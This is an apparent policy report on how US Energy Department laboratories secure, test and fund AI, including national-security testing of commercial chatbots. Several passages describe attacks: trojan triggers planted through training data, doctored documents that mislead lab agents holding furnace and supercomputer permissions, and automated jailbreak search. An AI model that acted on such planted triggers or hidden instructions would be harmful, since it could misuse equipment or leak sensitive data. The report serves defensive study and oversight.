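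A laboratory can keep a model's weights on a secure server and let users only send questions. It also has to limit the number of questions, because an outsider with enough answers can train an imitation. Withholding the weights also prevents legitimate users from inspecting the model or adapting it to their own work.

The Oak Ridge researchers also developed TraMark, which hides a different watermark in each participant's copy of a model. If a copy leaks, the owner can find out whose it was by querying it, without seeing its weights. In experiments, TraMark identified the source almost every time and did not reduce the model's accuracy. A watermark may deter a careless partner or a company that wants to sell the model, but it would do little against a foreign intelligence service, which would keep its copy where the owner could never query it.

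### Corrupting the result

An adversary who can alter the training data may be able to plant a "trojan", a hidden flaw that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, the reactor model could be accurate for every alloy except those with one unusual combination of ingredients, which it would always rate as tough. The accuracy tests described earlier would probably miss this, because no test sample would contain the trigger.

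IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a programme from 2020 on trojans, which are hidden flaws in a model that a particular input sets off. Sandia was one of the test teams. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to find trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but works much less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to reconstruct the input that sets off the flaw. It was arguably more successful but takes a lot of computing.

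Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and the research teams had to adapt them significantly. A laboratory whose model reads meshes or plasma measurements may therefore need its own detector. Removing a trojan without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem, so a laboratory that finds one may have to discard the model and pay to train another. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are too many possible texts to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

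Some models also develop "natural" trojans without an attacker's involvement. A model trained only on images of cows on grass may learn to detect the grass instead of the cow, and an adversary who discovers this shortcut can exploit it. Finding such flaws improves robustness as well as security.

Prevention therefore matters more than detection. In its *Genesis Mission Data Team* fact sheet, the Department of Energy promises records of each dataset's origin, audit trails and detailed access controls. These help with the laboratories' own data, though someone has to maintain them. They help less when a team starts from a company's model, as the Chandler team did with Meta's Llama, because the team inherits any flaws in the original and usually cannot check its training data.

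### Taking control of equipment

Many attacks on a model's prediction succeed only if an engineer acts on that prediction. When an AI agent runs a furnace or a particle accelerator, an attacker only has to manipulate the agent. Agents read documents as they work and cannot reliably distinguish information from instructions hidden in the text.

An AI agent that inherits all of its user's permissions can do more damage if it is misled. For example, if a scientist may read old reports, run simulations and operate a furnace, and her agent inherits all three permissions, a doctored report could lead it to misuse the other two within seconds. *AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security* (Grisham, 2026) lists "human vs agentic access" among the major challenges for the Genesis data team, which Grisham co-leads. The same slides show planned agents that would set up simulations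 and run "self-driving" laboratories.

The controls described earlier, which Genesis agent builders recommend, would limit the damage. For them to work, the laboratory must give the agent an identity separate from the scientist's and fit the furnace with a physical cut-off that software cannot override.

Human approval takes time. The automated rare-earth laboratory mentioned earlier ran a test every 16 minutes for two days. If a person had to approve each test, someone would have to stay on duty for two nights and would probably stop reading the requests long before the end. A laboratory can instead approve a range of temperatures in advance and let the agent work within it. This is faster, but it protects the equipment only if the people who set the range have anticipated everything that could go wrong within it.

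Supercomputer use needs limits too, because an agent stuck in a loop can use up a project's computing time and an intruder could use the account for other work. The American Science Cloud increases the possible damage, because its shared access would be as convenient for someone with a stolen account as for scientists.

These worries extend beyond the laboratories. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that concerns about agent security are holding back adoption in the government.

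### Harmless facts that are sensitive together

Unclassified reports might reveal sensitive information when combined, which security officials call the mosaic effect. For example, one report might give the composition of an alloy, another the neutron dose it survived, and a third the shipyard that ordered it. Together they might reveal how long a submarine's reactor can run.

A NASA rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Compilation* (2013), lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a sensitive connection that no single item reveals. The Energy Department's regulations also cover compilations of nuclear information. Specialists still disagree about how far such rules should go, since anyone could assemble the same public facts.

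AI makes assembling them much easier. A spy might once have needed months in a library to connect the three reports, but a search agent could do it in minutes. One of Genesis's main purposes is also to find unexpected connections across old records. According to Scientific American, the Mission will search the results of classified weapons tests along with unclassified nuclear research, some of it in handwritten notes.

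Reviewing documents one at a time does not catch dangerous combinations. A collection of 10,000 reports contains about 50 million pairs, too many to review, and a dangerous combination may involve three reports. A laboratory can restrict which collections an agent may search together, and it can review the agent's answers as well as its sources. However, restrictions may keep a materials scientist from finding a useful connection, and reviewing answers adds work for reviewers who are already busy. Classification reviews at Oak Ridge have risen 94% since 2021, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Safeguards and Security* budget chapter, partly because laboratories must digitise millions of pages.

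The Genesis data team also wants to store agents' reasoning and answers so that later models can learn from them. But the archive would collect the sensitive combinations in one place.

### Moving models between open and classified networks

Laboratories keep classified work on separate networks. Grisham describes green, yellow and red "security fabrics" for Genesis data, presumably in rising order of sensitivity. The order that created the Genesis Mission requires the Platform to follow classification, supply-chain and cybersecurity rules, according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025).

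Moving an open model onto a classified network is easier than moving a model off it. Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network and now runs OpenAI models there to study how plutonium ages, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer*. The laboratory must check what it brings in, and it must bring in each better version OpenAI releases to keep its weapons scientists from falling behind colleagues on the open network.

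Moving a model from the classified side to the open side is much harder than the reverse. If the reactor model has trained on weapons data, its weights may contain some of those data, and no reviewer can check by reading billions of numbers. The safe rule is to classify the model at the level of the most sensitive data it trained on. An improvement made on the classified side then stays there, even if it has nothing to do with weapons, and an open laboratory may have to pay to discover it again.

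OrangeSlices AI's *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data*, a trade publication's account of a panel discussion, reports that the laboratories have no common vocabulary for deciding which classification level applies to what information. No one has decided who owns a model that several laboratories have trained on their classified data. Federated training makes the ownership question more urgent because it removes the technical obstacle to building such a model.

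### The groups that study AI security

Oak Ridge National Laboratory founded its Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) in September 2023. The laboratory's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research* names the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security as partners and lists four initial subjects: cybersecurity, biometrics (such as face recognition), satellite imagery and mapping, and nuclear nonproliferation. GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* names another partner, the military research agency DARPA.

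The centre's best-documented product is Photon, software that looks for weaknesses in AI models. Photon starts with attacks from the published literature, refines those that work and searches for new ones. Its attacking programs share their results, and the cycle ends when they can do no further damage. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*, the software can try 60,000 "jailbreaks" (prompts meant to unlock behaviour that a model's developers have restricted) an hour on the Frontier supercomputer, and it keeps 1,920 graphics processors busy more than 95% of the time. The number of serious weaknesses that Photon finds, and how many the developers then fix, would be better measures of its value than these speed figures.

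Oak Ridge National Laboratory's descriptions of CAISER, including the centre's page, *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, give no budget or staff numbers. Some of the centre's funding may come from its partner agencies' appropriations.

Bhavya Kailkhura, who leads the "Safe and Responsible AI" research area in Livermore's Data Science Institute, works with materials scientists and biologists on ways to stress-test their models, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery*. In April 2026, Livermore and the Energy Department's cybersecurity office opened the Mjölnir AI Testbed. Electricity companies can upload a model to see how easily an attacker could manipulate it or extract private data, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch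 AI Testbed* (2026). The testbed runs the same tests on every model, so a company can compare models before buying one.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes four projects at the lab that the same cybersecurity office funds. STAISYS simulates attacks on AI systems that help run energy infrastructure. The other three mainly use AI to detect or respond to attacks on the grid, so counting all four as research on securing AI would overstate the total.

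Pacific Northwest National Laboratory set up a centre for trustworthy and secure AI in May 2024 (Cooper, 2024, *PNNL Establishes New Center to Advance AI Research & Development*). The laboratory also uses AI to help defend its own network (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2026, *AI Effort Moves from Novelty to Front Lines*), but this is a cybersecurity tool. It protects computers in general and does not make AI models harder to attack.

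Some of this research is done without the backing of a dedicated centre. A Los Alamos team developed a way to detect attacks on models that combine images and text, and reports that it beat existing defences. The team used laboratory-directed funds, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *LANL* article, so the project would not appear in a search for AI security in the department's budget request.

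### Guards, clearances and firewalls

Ordinary site security has a budget line that is much easier to find:

| Office of Science safeguards and security | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | $82.5 million | $89.1 million |
| Guards | $57.4 million | $59.6 million |
| Everything else, including clearances and alarms | $50.1 million | $53.8 million |
| Total | $190.0 million | $202.5 million |

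This money supports nearly 550 physical security staff and 170 cybersecurity staff at the office's ten laboratories and three federal sites. NNSA's laboratories have separate security budgets.

Part of the 2027 request would protect AI by helping to secure the American Science Cloud and vet the people who ask to use it. This work matters because a stolen password is probably a more likely way to lose the reactor model's weights than anything CAISER studies. But it is not AI research. The same guards and firewalls would protect a particle accelerator, and they would not reveal a trojan in a model that an authorised user had uploaded.

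The amount for AI also cannot be separated out. The DOE Office of Science says in one place that the $6.6 million increase for cybersecurity is to meet a federal monitoring requirement, and in another that it supports stricter network controls and the Science Cloud. Most of the $190 million pays for fences, salaries and background checks, so including all of it in a total for AI assurance would overstate that total.

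### Open science and its risks

Each new user of the Genesis platform adds an account that somebody could steal. At the 2024 hearing Barrasso called America's open research "the envy of the world" but also "a rich target". He cited a report by Strider Technologies, a private intelligence company, which found that China's Communist Party had targeted more than 160 Chinese nationals who worked at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021. He also said he believed most foreign researchers at the laboratories collaborate in good faith. Joe Manchin, then the committee's chairman, wanted tighter security that would not stifle the laboratories or cut them off from scientists abroad.

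Openness also improves security. IARPA released its trojan datasets and ran a public leaderboard so that researchers anywhere could develop better detectors. Fewer researchers took part than IARPA had hoped, but Reese and colleagues still consider open collaboration crucial because attackers keep inventing new methods. Publishing a model also lets outside scientists find honest mistakes in it and build on it without repeating the training.

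Secrecy can hide failures from the people who should correct them. Senator Barrasso complained that the Department of Energy had classified a study of counterintelligence at its laboratories after receiving an unclassified version. He suspected that the department might be hiding its own failures.

How much to release depends on the model. If the reactor model covers only common steels, a rival gains little from a copy and outside checking is valuable. If it covers naval alloys, the gain to a rival outweighs the value of outside checking. In doubtful cases there is a good argument for waiting, because a laboratory cannot take back a model it has published.

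As a compromise, a laboratory could publish the test results and let outsiders query the model on a secure server. They could look for wrong predictions but could not analyse the model's weights for a trojan. The laboratory would have to rely on its own staff for that analysis or give a copy of the model to a few trusted outsiders.

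## How laboratories test companies' models for national-security risks

Laboratories also test AI models that they did not build. Since 2024, scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories have helped companies determine whether their chatbots could help a user make a weapon, which the companies may have no way of knowing on their own.

### Why companies need cleared scientists

If a commercial model answers a question about nuclear weapon design, the company's engineers cannot tell whether the answer is accurate, because the correct information is classified. A weapons designer at Livermore could tell, but could not send the company a list of the model's mistakes, because the list would reveal the right answers. Even a good set of test questions can reveal which facts matter. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went to NNSA because this information is so sensitive, according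 to the company's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*.

In biology, by contrast, much of the relevant knowledge is in open journals, and a company can hire people who know it. The laboratories mainly offer working lab space and staff who can run realistic experiments safely.

### How an evaluation works

Testers start by describing a threat precisely, because a question like "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test. They might ask whether the model could help a student with no laboratory experience complete a procedure that normally takes a year of training. This question specifies the user, the task and what counts as success.

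Experts then write the questions or tasks. To test practical skills they use proxy tasks, which are harmless but need the same techniques as the dangerous work. Some people attempt the tasks with the model and others without it, and the difference is called uplift:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

People tested without the model should still have textbooks and a search engine, because a real attacker would. Otherwise the model's measured effect would include information anyone could look up.

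Small trials produce very uncertain estimates. If 12 of 20 people succeed with the model and 8 of 20 succeed without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +50. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 10 to 30, but few laboratories have bench space for 400 volunteers.

The graders should not know who used the model. Refusals complicate grading because a cleverer prompt might extract an answer that the model refused to give. Companies therefore often give government testers versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. A test without safeguards measures the worst the model could reveal,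 so measuring what users can actually get requires testing the public version.

After testing, the testers report to the government and the company. The company needs enough detail to fix any problems they found, but its staff may not be cleared to read the full report.

Many evaluations are looser than this. In red teaming, experts try to make the model misbehave. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it does not measure how much the model adds to what a person could do alone.

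### Los Alamos and OpenAI

In July 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced a study in which people would carry out and troubleshoot a series of safe, standard proxy tasks at a laboratory bench, helped by GPT-4o, which could handle images and speech as well as text. Earlier experiments had mostly tested people on written work with a text-only model. The team planned to measure how much the model increased the number of tasks people completed and how accurately they did them.

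A bench test can find things a written test misses. Someone may know every step of a procedure and still contaminate the sample, and a model that can process images of the bench might detect the mistake.

Early descriptions of OpenAI's work with Los Alamos differ on who would be tested. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) describes an initial experiment in which AI helps someone who may have no molecular biology skills with basic biomedical tasks, whereas Los Alamos wrote of assessing experts. Before deciding what to restrict, a company would need to study both groups to learn whether a model can substitute for training and whether it helps people who already have the skills.

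The study's design is better documented than its results. A year into the work, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) still described the partners as laying the groundwork for safeguards. Bench studies are slow because someone has to recruit, supervise and grade the volunteers, while companies may release several new models in a year. Newer models have since surpassed GPT-4o, so an uplift figure for it would now be mainly of historical interest.

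### NNSA and Anthropic

NNSA began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could use it to help develop nuclear weapons. The work took place in a top-secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading commercial model. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic later described the work without saying how often Claude gave a worrying answer.

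In 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that came out of this testing. The program separates conversations that may involve work on nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so neither could show the other its best evidence. NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share, and Anthropic built the classifier from that list. Anthropic then generated test prompts from NNSA's examples, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

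The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts in this set and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. If Anthropic refined the classifier on the same prompts it used for scoring, these scores are probably somewhat too high, because a classifier tends to do better on prompts used to refine it than on new ones.

### How many of the alarms are false?

The classifier's only errors in the test were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed. These made up 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). In real use nearly all conversations are harmless, so even a low false-positive rate could make a large share of alarms false.

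Let *p* be the share of conversations that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the classifier detects, and *f* the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. Then

share of alarms that are false = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*]

If 100 of a million conversations are harmful and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, it would catch about 95 of the harmful ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. About 91% of its alarms would then be false. The table uses the measured detection rate of 94.8%, but the share of conversations that are harmful and the share of harmless ones that are flagged are assumptions.

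| Harmful conversations | False share of alarms if *f* = 0.1% | False share of alarms if *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 51% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 99% |

Anthropic measured a false-positive rate, *f*, of zero, but on only about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless conversations would have a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors on a test of that size. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, *f* has to be below about 0.01% for most alarms to be real. To show that with 95% confidence, Anthropic would need to test about 32,000 harmless conversations that resemble real traffic and get no false alarms.

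When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some real conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second step, in which software reviews several flagged conversations together. Such a step can make a mediocre classifier useful. If it dismissed 99% of the 1,000 false alarms in the example and kept all the real ones, about one in ten of the remaining alarms would be false.

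Missed conversations are harder to deal with, because nobody reviews them. Anthropic says the experimental classifier monitors "a percentage" of Claude's traffic. If it monitored a quarter, it would catch only about 24 of the 100 harmful conversations. Anthropic also reports that the classifier flagged the company's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. This fairly tests whether it recognises openly alarming prompts, but a careful attacker would write less obvious ones.

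### Who does what, and who pays

CAISI is the companies' main government contact for testing. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before and after a model's release, including in classified settings. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

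The laboratories take part in this work through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. Its founding members in November 2024 included the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and ten Department of Energy laboratories. The department lists Argonne, Livermore, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Sandia among the ten. Members jointly develop test methods and run red-teaming exercises. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

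Each member of the taskforce contributes its own experts, equipment and resources, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. So if a Livermore scientist spends a week testing a chatbot, the Energy Department presumably pays, and CAISI's budget would not include the cost.

The government organises tests of hacking ability differently. Executive Order 14409, which the president signed in June 2026, directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House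 had completed the voluntary framework by early August.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not name the Energy Department, although the lead agencies may bring in others. The laboratories' most distinctive contribution is still their nuclear expertise. Thirty days is long enough for thousands of automated hacking tests but too short for a bench study like the one at Los Alamos.

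### CAISI's budget for 2027

| Proposal or law | Amount for CAISI | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Provides money |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | Asks Congress for money |
| House authorisation bill, H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | Sets a ceiling but provides no money |
| Withdrawn amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100 million | Nothing |

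About $11 million of the requested increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems. Another $5 million would support research and the publication of evaluations, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). NIST would also hire 34 more people for its AI work.

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously in June 2026. The bill would establish CAISI in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its funding ceiling is lower than the White House's request, and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he favoured a higher one. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered a $100 million amendment and then withdrew it, according to the House Science Committee's record.

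The fiscal 2027 Commerce bills will decide how much CAISI gets. The House version would give NIST's main research account $725 million, a cut of $119 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. That comparison excludes about $405 million that Congress added in 2026 for one-time local projects. If CAISI grows within the smaller total, other measurement research has to shrink further. The Senate's draft supports AI research at NIST in general terms, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

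Congress can set CAISI's share in the statement that accompanies the final law. It did this for 2026, directing at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and up to $10 million of that to CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. Until a new law passes, CAISI has to plan for roughly the 2026 rate, which makes it hard to hire for a budget almost three times as large.

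### Can outsiders check the results?

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing, citing its work on the weaknesses of Chinese models, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The pause came even though the budget request had asked Congress in April for money to publish evaluations.

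Secrecy is easy to defend where the details would help an attacker. Nobody should publish NNSA's test questions or the answers that worried its scientists. Secrecy is much harder to defend for summary figures, such as the detection rate Anthropic published for its classifier, which does not help anyone build a bomb.

Outsiders with security clearances could check work that the public cannot see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for hacking ability and decides which models cross it, so nobody independent can catch a mistake. It proposes that other federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. This would take extra time, but these centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff.

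Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has called Anthropic's nuclear safeguards "security theater". Khlaaf argues in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear* that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

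A classifier's alarms do not prove that the model could have provided dangerous information. But a capable model might combine scattered public facts into something sensitive (the mosaic effect) or work out some of the physics itself. Cleared scientists can check whether this happens, but as long as their findings stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the danger the classifier is meant to prevent is real.

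### What happens if a company refuses?

Testing is voluntary, so a company can decline, leave out its most worrying model or ignore the results. Executive Order 14409 says that its section on model testing does not authorise requiring a licence to release a model. Some members of Congress have proposed making testing compulsory. The agreements cover only the companies that signed them. CAISI can download a Chinese model with open weights and test it, but it cannot count on seeing the model before release.

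So far the main American developers have cooperated, partly because the government can tell them things they cannot learn elsewhere. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, but Anthropic still renegotiated its agreement with CAISI (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). Cooperation that survives such a dispute is fairly robust, but testers have not yet found a serious danger just before a profitable release, which would strain it more.

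### Testing a partner's product

The laboratories rely on the companies whose models they test to supply tools for their own research. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer, and companies have promised the Genesis Mission large amounts of computing time and model access. When OpenAI described the biology study, it said the partnership would both advance scientific research and help to understand and reduce risks. A laboratory that reports a serious danger might delay a tool that its own scientists are waiting for.

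NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a smaller version of the same problem. It joined the Genesis Mission in August, but will do that work through its centres for manufacturing and critical infrastructure, not through CAISI (NIST, 2026). CAISI also has to recruit from a small group of specialists, many of whom have worked for the companies. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up Anthropic shares to run CAISI but lost the job after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

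Several things reduce the conflict. The Energy Department's laboratory contracts require contractors to avoid conflicts of interest, and weapons scientists have strong professional reasons to take proliferation seriously. Los Alamos gave the OpenAI work to its AI Risks Technical Assessment Group, a better choice than the people who run OpenAI's models for research. There is no public evidence that a laboratory has softened a finding, but secrecy would make such evidence hard to find. A laboratory with no large agreement with the company could repeat a sample of the tests, and the department could publish who paid for each evaluation.

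### Why a pass says little about the reactor model

National-security testers are reassured when a chatbot answers questions about weapons badly, so a model that knew no science would do very well on their test. Reactor engineers, by contrast, need a model that answers well, because a part may crack if it is wrong about steel.

The methods do not transfer well either. The reactor model returns a number, so there is no conversation for a classifier to screen. Its main risk is that an honest engineer will trust a wrong prediction, which a test built around malicious users would not detect. A laboratory still needs the held-out irradiation tests and uncertainty estimates described earlier.

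Some laboratory models need both kinds of test, including Genesis-Science-1, whose developers plan to release its weights, and the viral protein models at Los Alamos. CAISI's agreements are with companies that make commercial systems. It has named five of them, and Arcee AI, the department's partner on Genesis-Science-1, is not one. The department would have to arrange the national-security test itself, perhaps with the same scientists who test other developers' models.

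## How much of the money goes to assurance

The Department of Energy's 2027 budget request gives no figure for AI assurance work, so any estimate has to start from the lists of projects the department has funded. Judging by those lists, projects devoted to assurance receive less than 1% of the money in the first year of Genesis awards. Other projects do some assurance work while building their models, and a plausible allowance for that work brings assurance's total share to about 1% to 9%.

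### What the budget request contains

The Department of Energy's 2027 budget justification divides the Office of Science's money mainly by scientific field. Its summary table has no row for AI or for checking AI. The most closely related row is Safeguards and Security, the site-security budget described earlier. In the chapter on advanced computing, the department promises a "secure platform" and more "robustness of computing", but the second phrase refers to hardware.

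The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum*, the chapter on the proposed $1.2 billion office, lists supercomputers, building improvements, partnerships with companies, and possible prize competitions for quantum computers, but no activity for the safety, security or robustness of AI. The office would also track the Genesis Mission's performance, which could include how often its models fail, but the chapter does not mention failures. The chapter is four pages and leaves most research to other offices, so this omission is weak evidence about the Mission as a whole.

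NNSA has long funded verification and validation as a separate part of its weapons-simulation programme. It set up that work for physics codes, so the amount spent on it would not show how much goes to checking AI.

### A way to count

Without an official figure, the share can be estimated as

share = (*D* + *wE*) / *T*

*T* is the total funding in a set of awards. *D* is the funding for projects dedicated to assurance. *E* is the funding for projects that build or use AI but include some assurance work, and *w* is the assumed fraction of *E* that pays for that work.

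As an invented example, suppose *T* is $300 million, *D* is $6 million and *E* is $60 million. If *w* is 0.05, the share is (6 + 3) / 300, or 3%. If *w* is 0.3, it is (6 + 18) / 300, or 8%. The dedicated projects account for 2% whatever *w* is, and each increase of 0.1 in *w* adds two percentage points.

Nobody publishes *w*, so the estimates below assume a low value of 0.05 and a high value of 0.3. For the reactor model, 5% of a $750,000 award is $37,500, enough to pay one scientist for perhaps a month of scoring the model on old tests. With 30%, or $225,000, the team could study where the model fails and perhaps pay for a few new measurements.

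The coding rule is as follows:

- **Dedicated (*D*):** the project's main subject is testing or protecting an AI system.
- **Embedded (*E*):** the project has another main purpose, but its title or its own official description promises AI that is safe, secure, robust, reliable, verified or privacy-preserving, or that estimates its uncertainty.
- **Neither:** everything else, including projects that use AI to make a reactor, a power grid or a waste store safer.

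Most lists give a total but no amounts for individual projects. For these lists, the estimates are based either on dividing the total equally among the projects or on counting projects instead of money.

### December 2025: the shared platform

The first Genesis awards came to just over $320 million. Strategic Partnerships, a consultancy, lists six sums totaling $313.4 million. The Department of Energy's *Topical Funding Opportunity Awards* page has seven AI announcements for that month, and the seventh probably accounts for the difference.

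The largest sum was $87 million, for which the Department of Energy lists 31 entries on subjects such as enzymes, fusion materials and humanoid laboratory robots. None is plainly about testing or protecting AI. The closest is Oak Ridge's "Testbed for Multi-Agent Autonomous Science", which might be for finding out how agents fail or only for building them. Moving it into *E* would add less than 0.3 percentage points to the December share.

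Two other awards clearly belong in *E*. The Department of Energy gave $40 million to the American Science Cloud, whose design includes access control and secure enclaves, according to the department's slides (2026). ModCon received $30 million for two years, and its teams include one for safety and security and another for evaluation. Neither award has a published breakdown, so the size of the safety and security team is unclear.

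Two more awards, MIRAGE and FASTMath, are ambiguous. MIRAGE, a materials project on a $47.6 million list from the Department of Energy (2025), has "Reliable/Interpretable AI" in its title, but Argonne National Laboratory describes it as using AI to understand how materials wear down and heal themselves at the nanoscale, which is mainly capability work. FASTMath, one of three institutes that share $78.8 million on another Department of Energy list, develops mathematics for simulations. Its members include specialists in uncertainty quantification, but much of their work would be useful without any AI.

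The December share is 1% if *E* includes only ModCon and the Science Cloud and *w* is 0.05. Adding MIRAGE and FASTMath at the average size for their lists raises *E* to about $106 million, and the share is then 10% if *w* is 0.3. *D* is zero in both cases.

The main estimate leaves the $87 million list out of *E*. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) says that 37 "foundational" awards will make AI systems "robust, reliable, and rigorously validated", but that sentence covers all 37 awards at once and does not say what any of them will test. On a more generous reading, counting the whole list would raise the upper figure to 18%.

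### July 2026: nine projects out of 278

In its March 2026 call for proposals, the Department of Energy included a topic specifically for assurance, Topic 20, "Cybersecurity for AI-driven Science Workflows". It sought tools to probe scientific models for weaknesses, detect tampering with data, and stop attacks while a model is running. It also required teams working on robustness to measure the trade-off between a model's resistance to attack and its accuracy. Two narrower parts of other topics covered trustworthy mathematical reasoning and trustworthy AI that writes scientific software.

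The July list from the Department of Energy (2026) has 278 titles, and nine are clearly dedicated to assurance:

| Subject | Lead institutions |
|---|---|
| Resistance to adversarial attack | Arizona, Arkansas, North Carolina State, North Dakota |
| Protecting integrity and trust while a system runs | Old Dominion, Texas at Arlington, Hawaii |
| Tracing threats through records of data and workflows | Argonne |
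| Controlling errors in AI-enabled computing | North Carolina at Charlotte |

Nine of 278 projects is 3.2%. If applications and awards had been spread evenly over the call's 21 topics, each topic would have had about 13 projects.

A national laboratory leads only one of the nine projects, although laboratories lead 87 of the 278 projects overall. The call required partners from at least two of three groups (laboratories, companies, and universities or non-profits), so laboratories may be doing some of the work on the other eight. Who leads a project is a poor guide to who works on it. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026) lists seven projects that the laboratory leads and 30 others to which it contributes.

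Eight of the nine titles concern attacks, tampering or trust in running systems. None is about misuse or engineers relying too much on a model. This is unsurprising because the call was for security work, but it means very little of the dedicated money goes to safety as distinct from security.

Another 17 titles fit *E*. Five of them promise some treatment of uncertainty, for example in models of clouds or underground fractures. Several others were hard to code:

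| Project | Why it is ambiguous | Code |
|---|---|---|
| GATEKEEPER | Uses AI to guard isolated computers, which may protect AI models or only ordinary data | *E* |
| SAFE-BOLT | Makes a two-armed laboratory robot safer, which could be AI safety or conventional robotics | *E* |
| SHIELD | Promises "secure" AI with human involvement, but for designing and licensing reactors | *E* |
| Verified physics code, Johns Hopkins | Checks the code an AI system writes, not the system itself | *E* |
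| Safety cases for waste repositories, Nevada, Reno | Uses AI to argue that a physical site is safe | Neither |
| Prometheus, Idaho National Laboratory | The one-word title reveals nothing | Neither, or *E* in the high estimate |

By number of projects, the share is 3.5% if *w* is 0.05 and 5% if *w* is 0.3. Someone else might classify a few titles differently, but moving one title into or out of *D* changes the share by less than half a percentage point.

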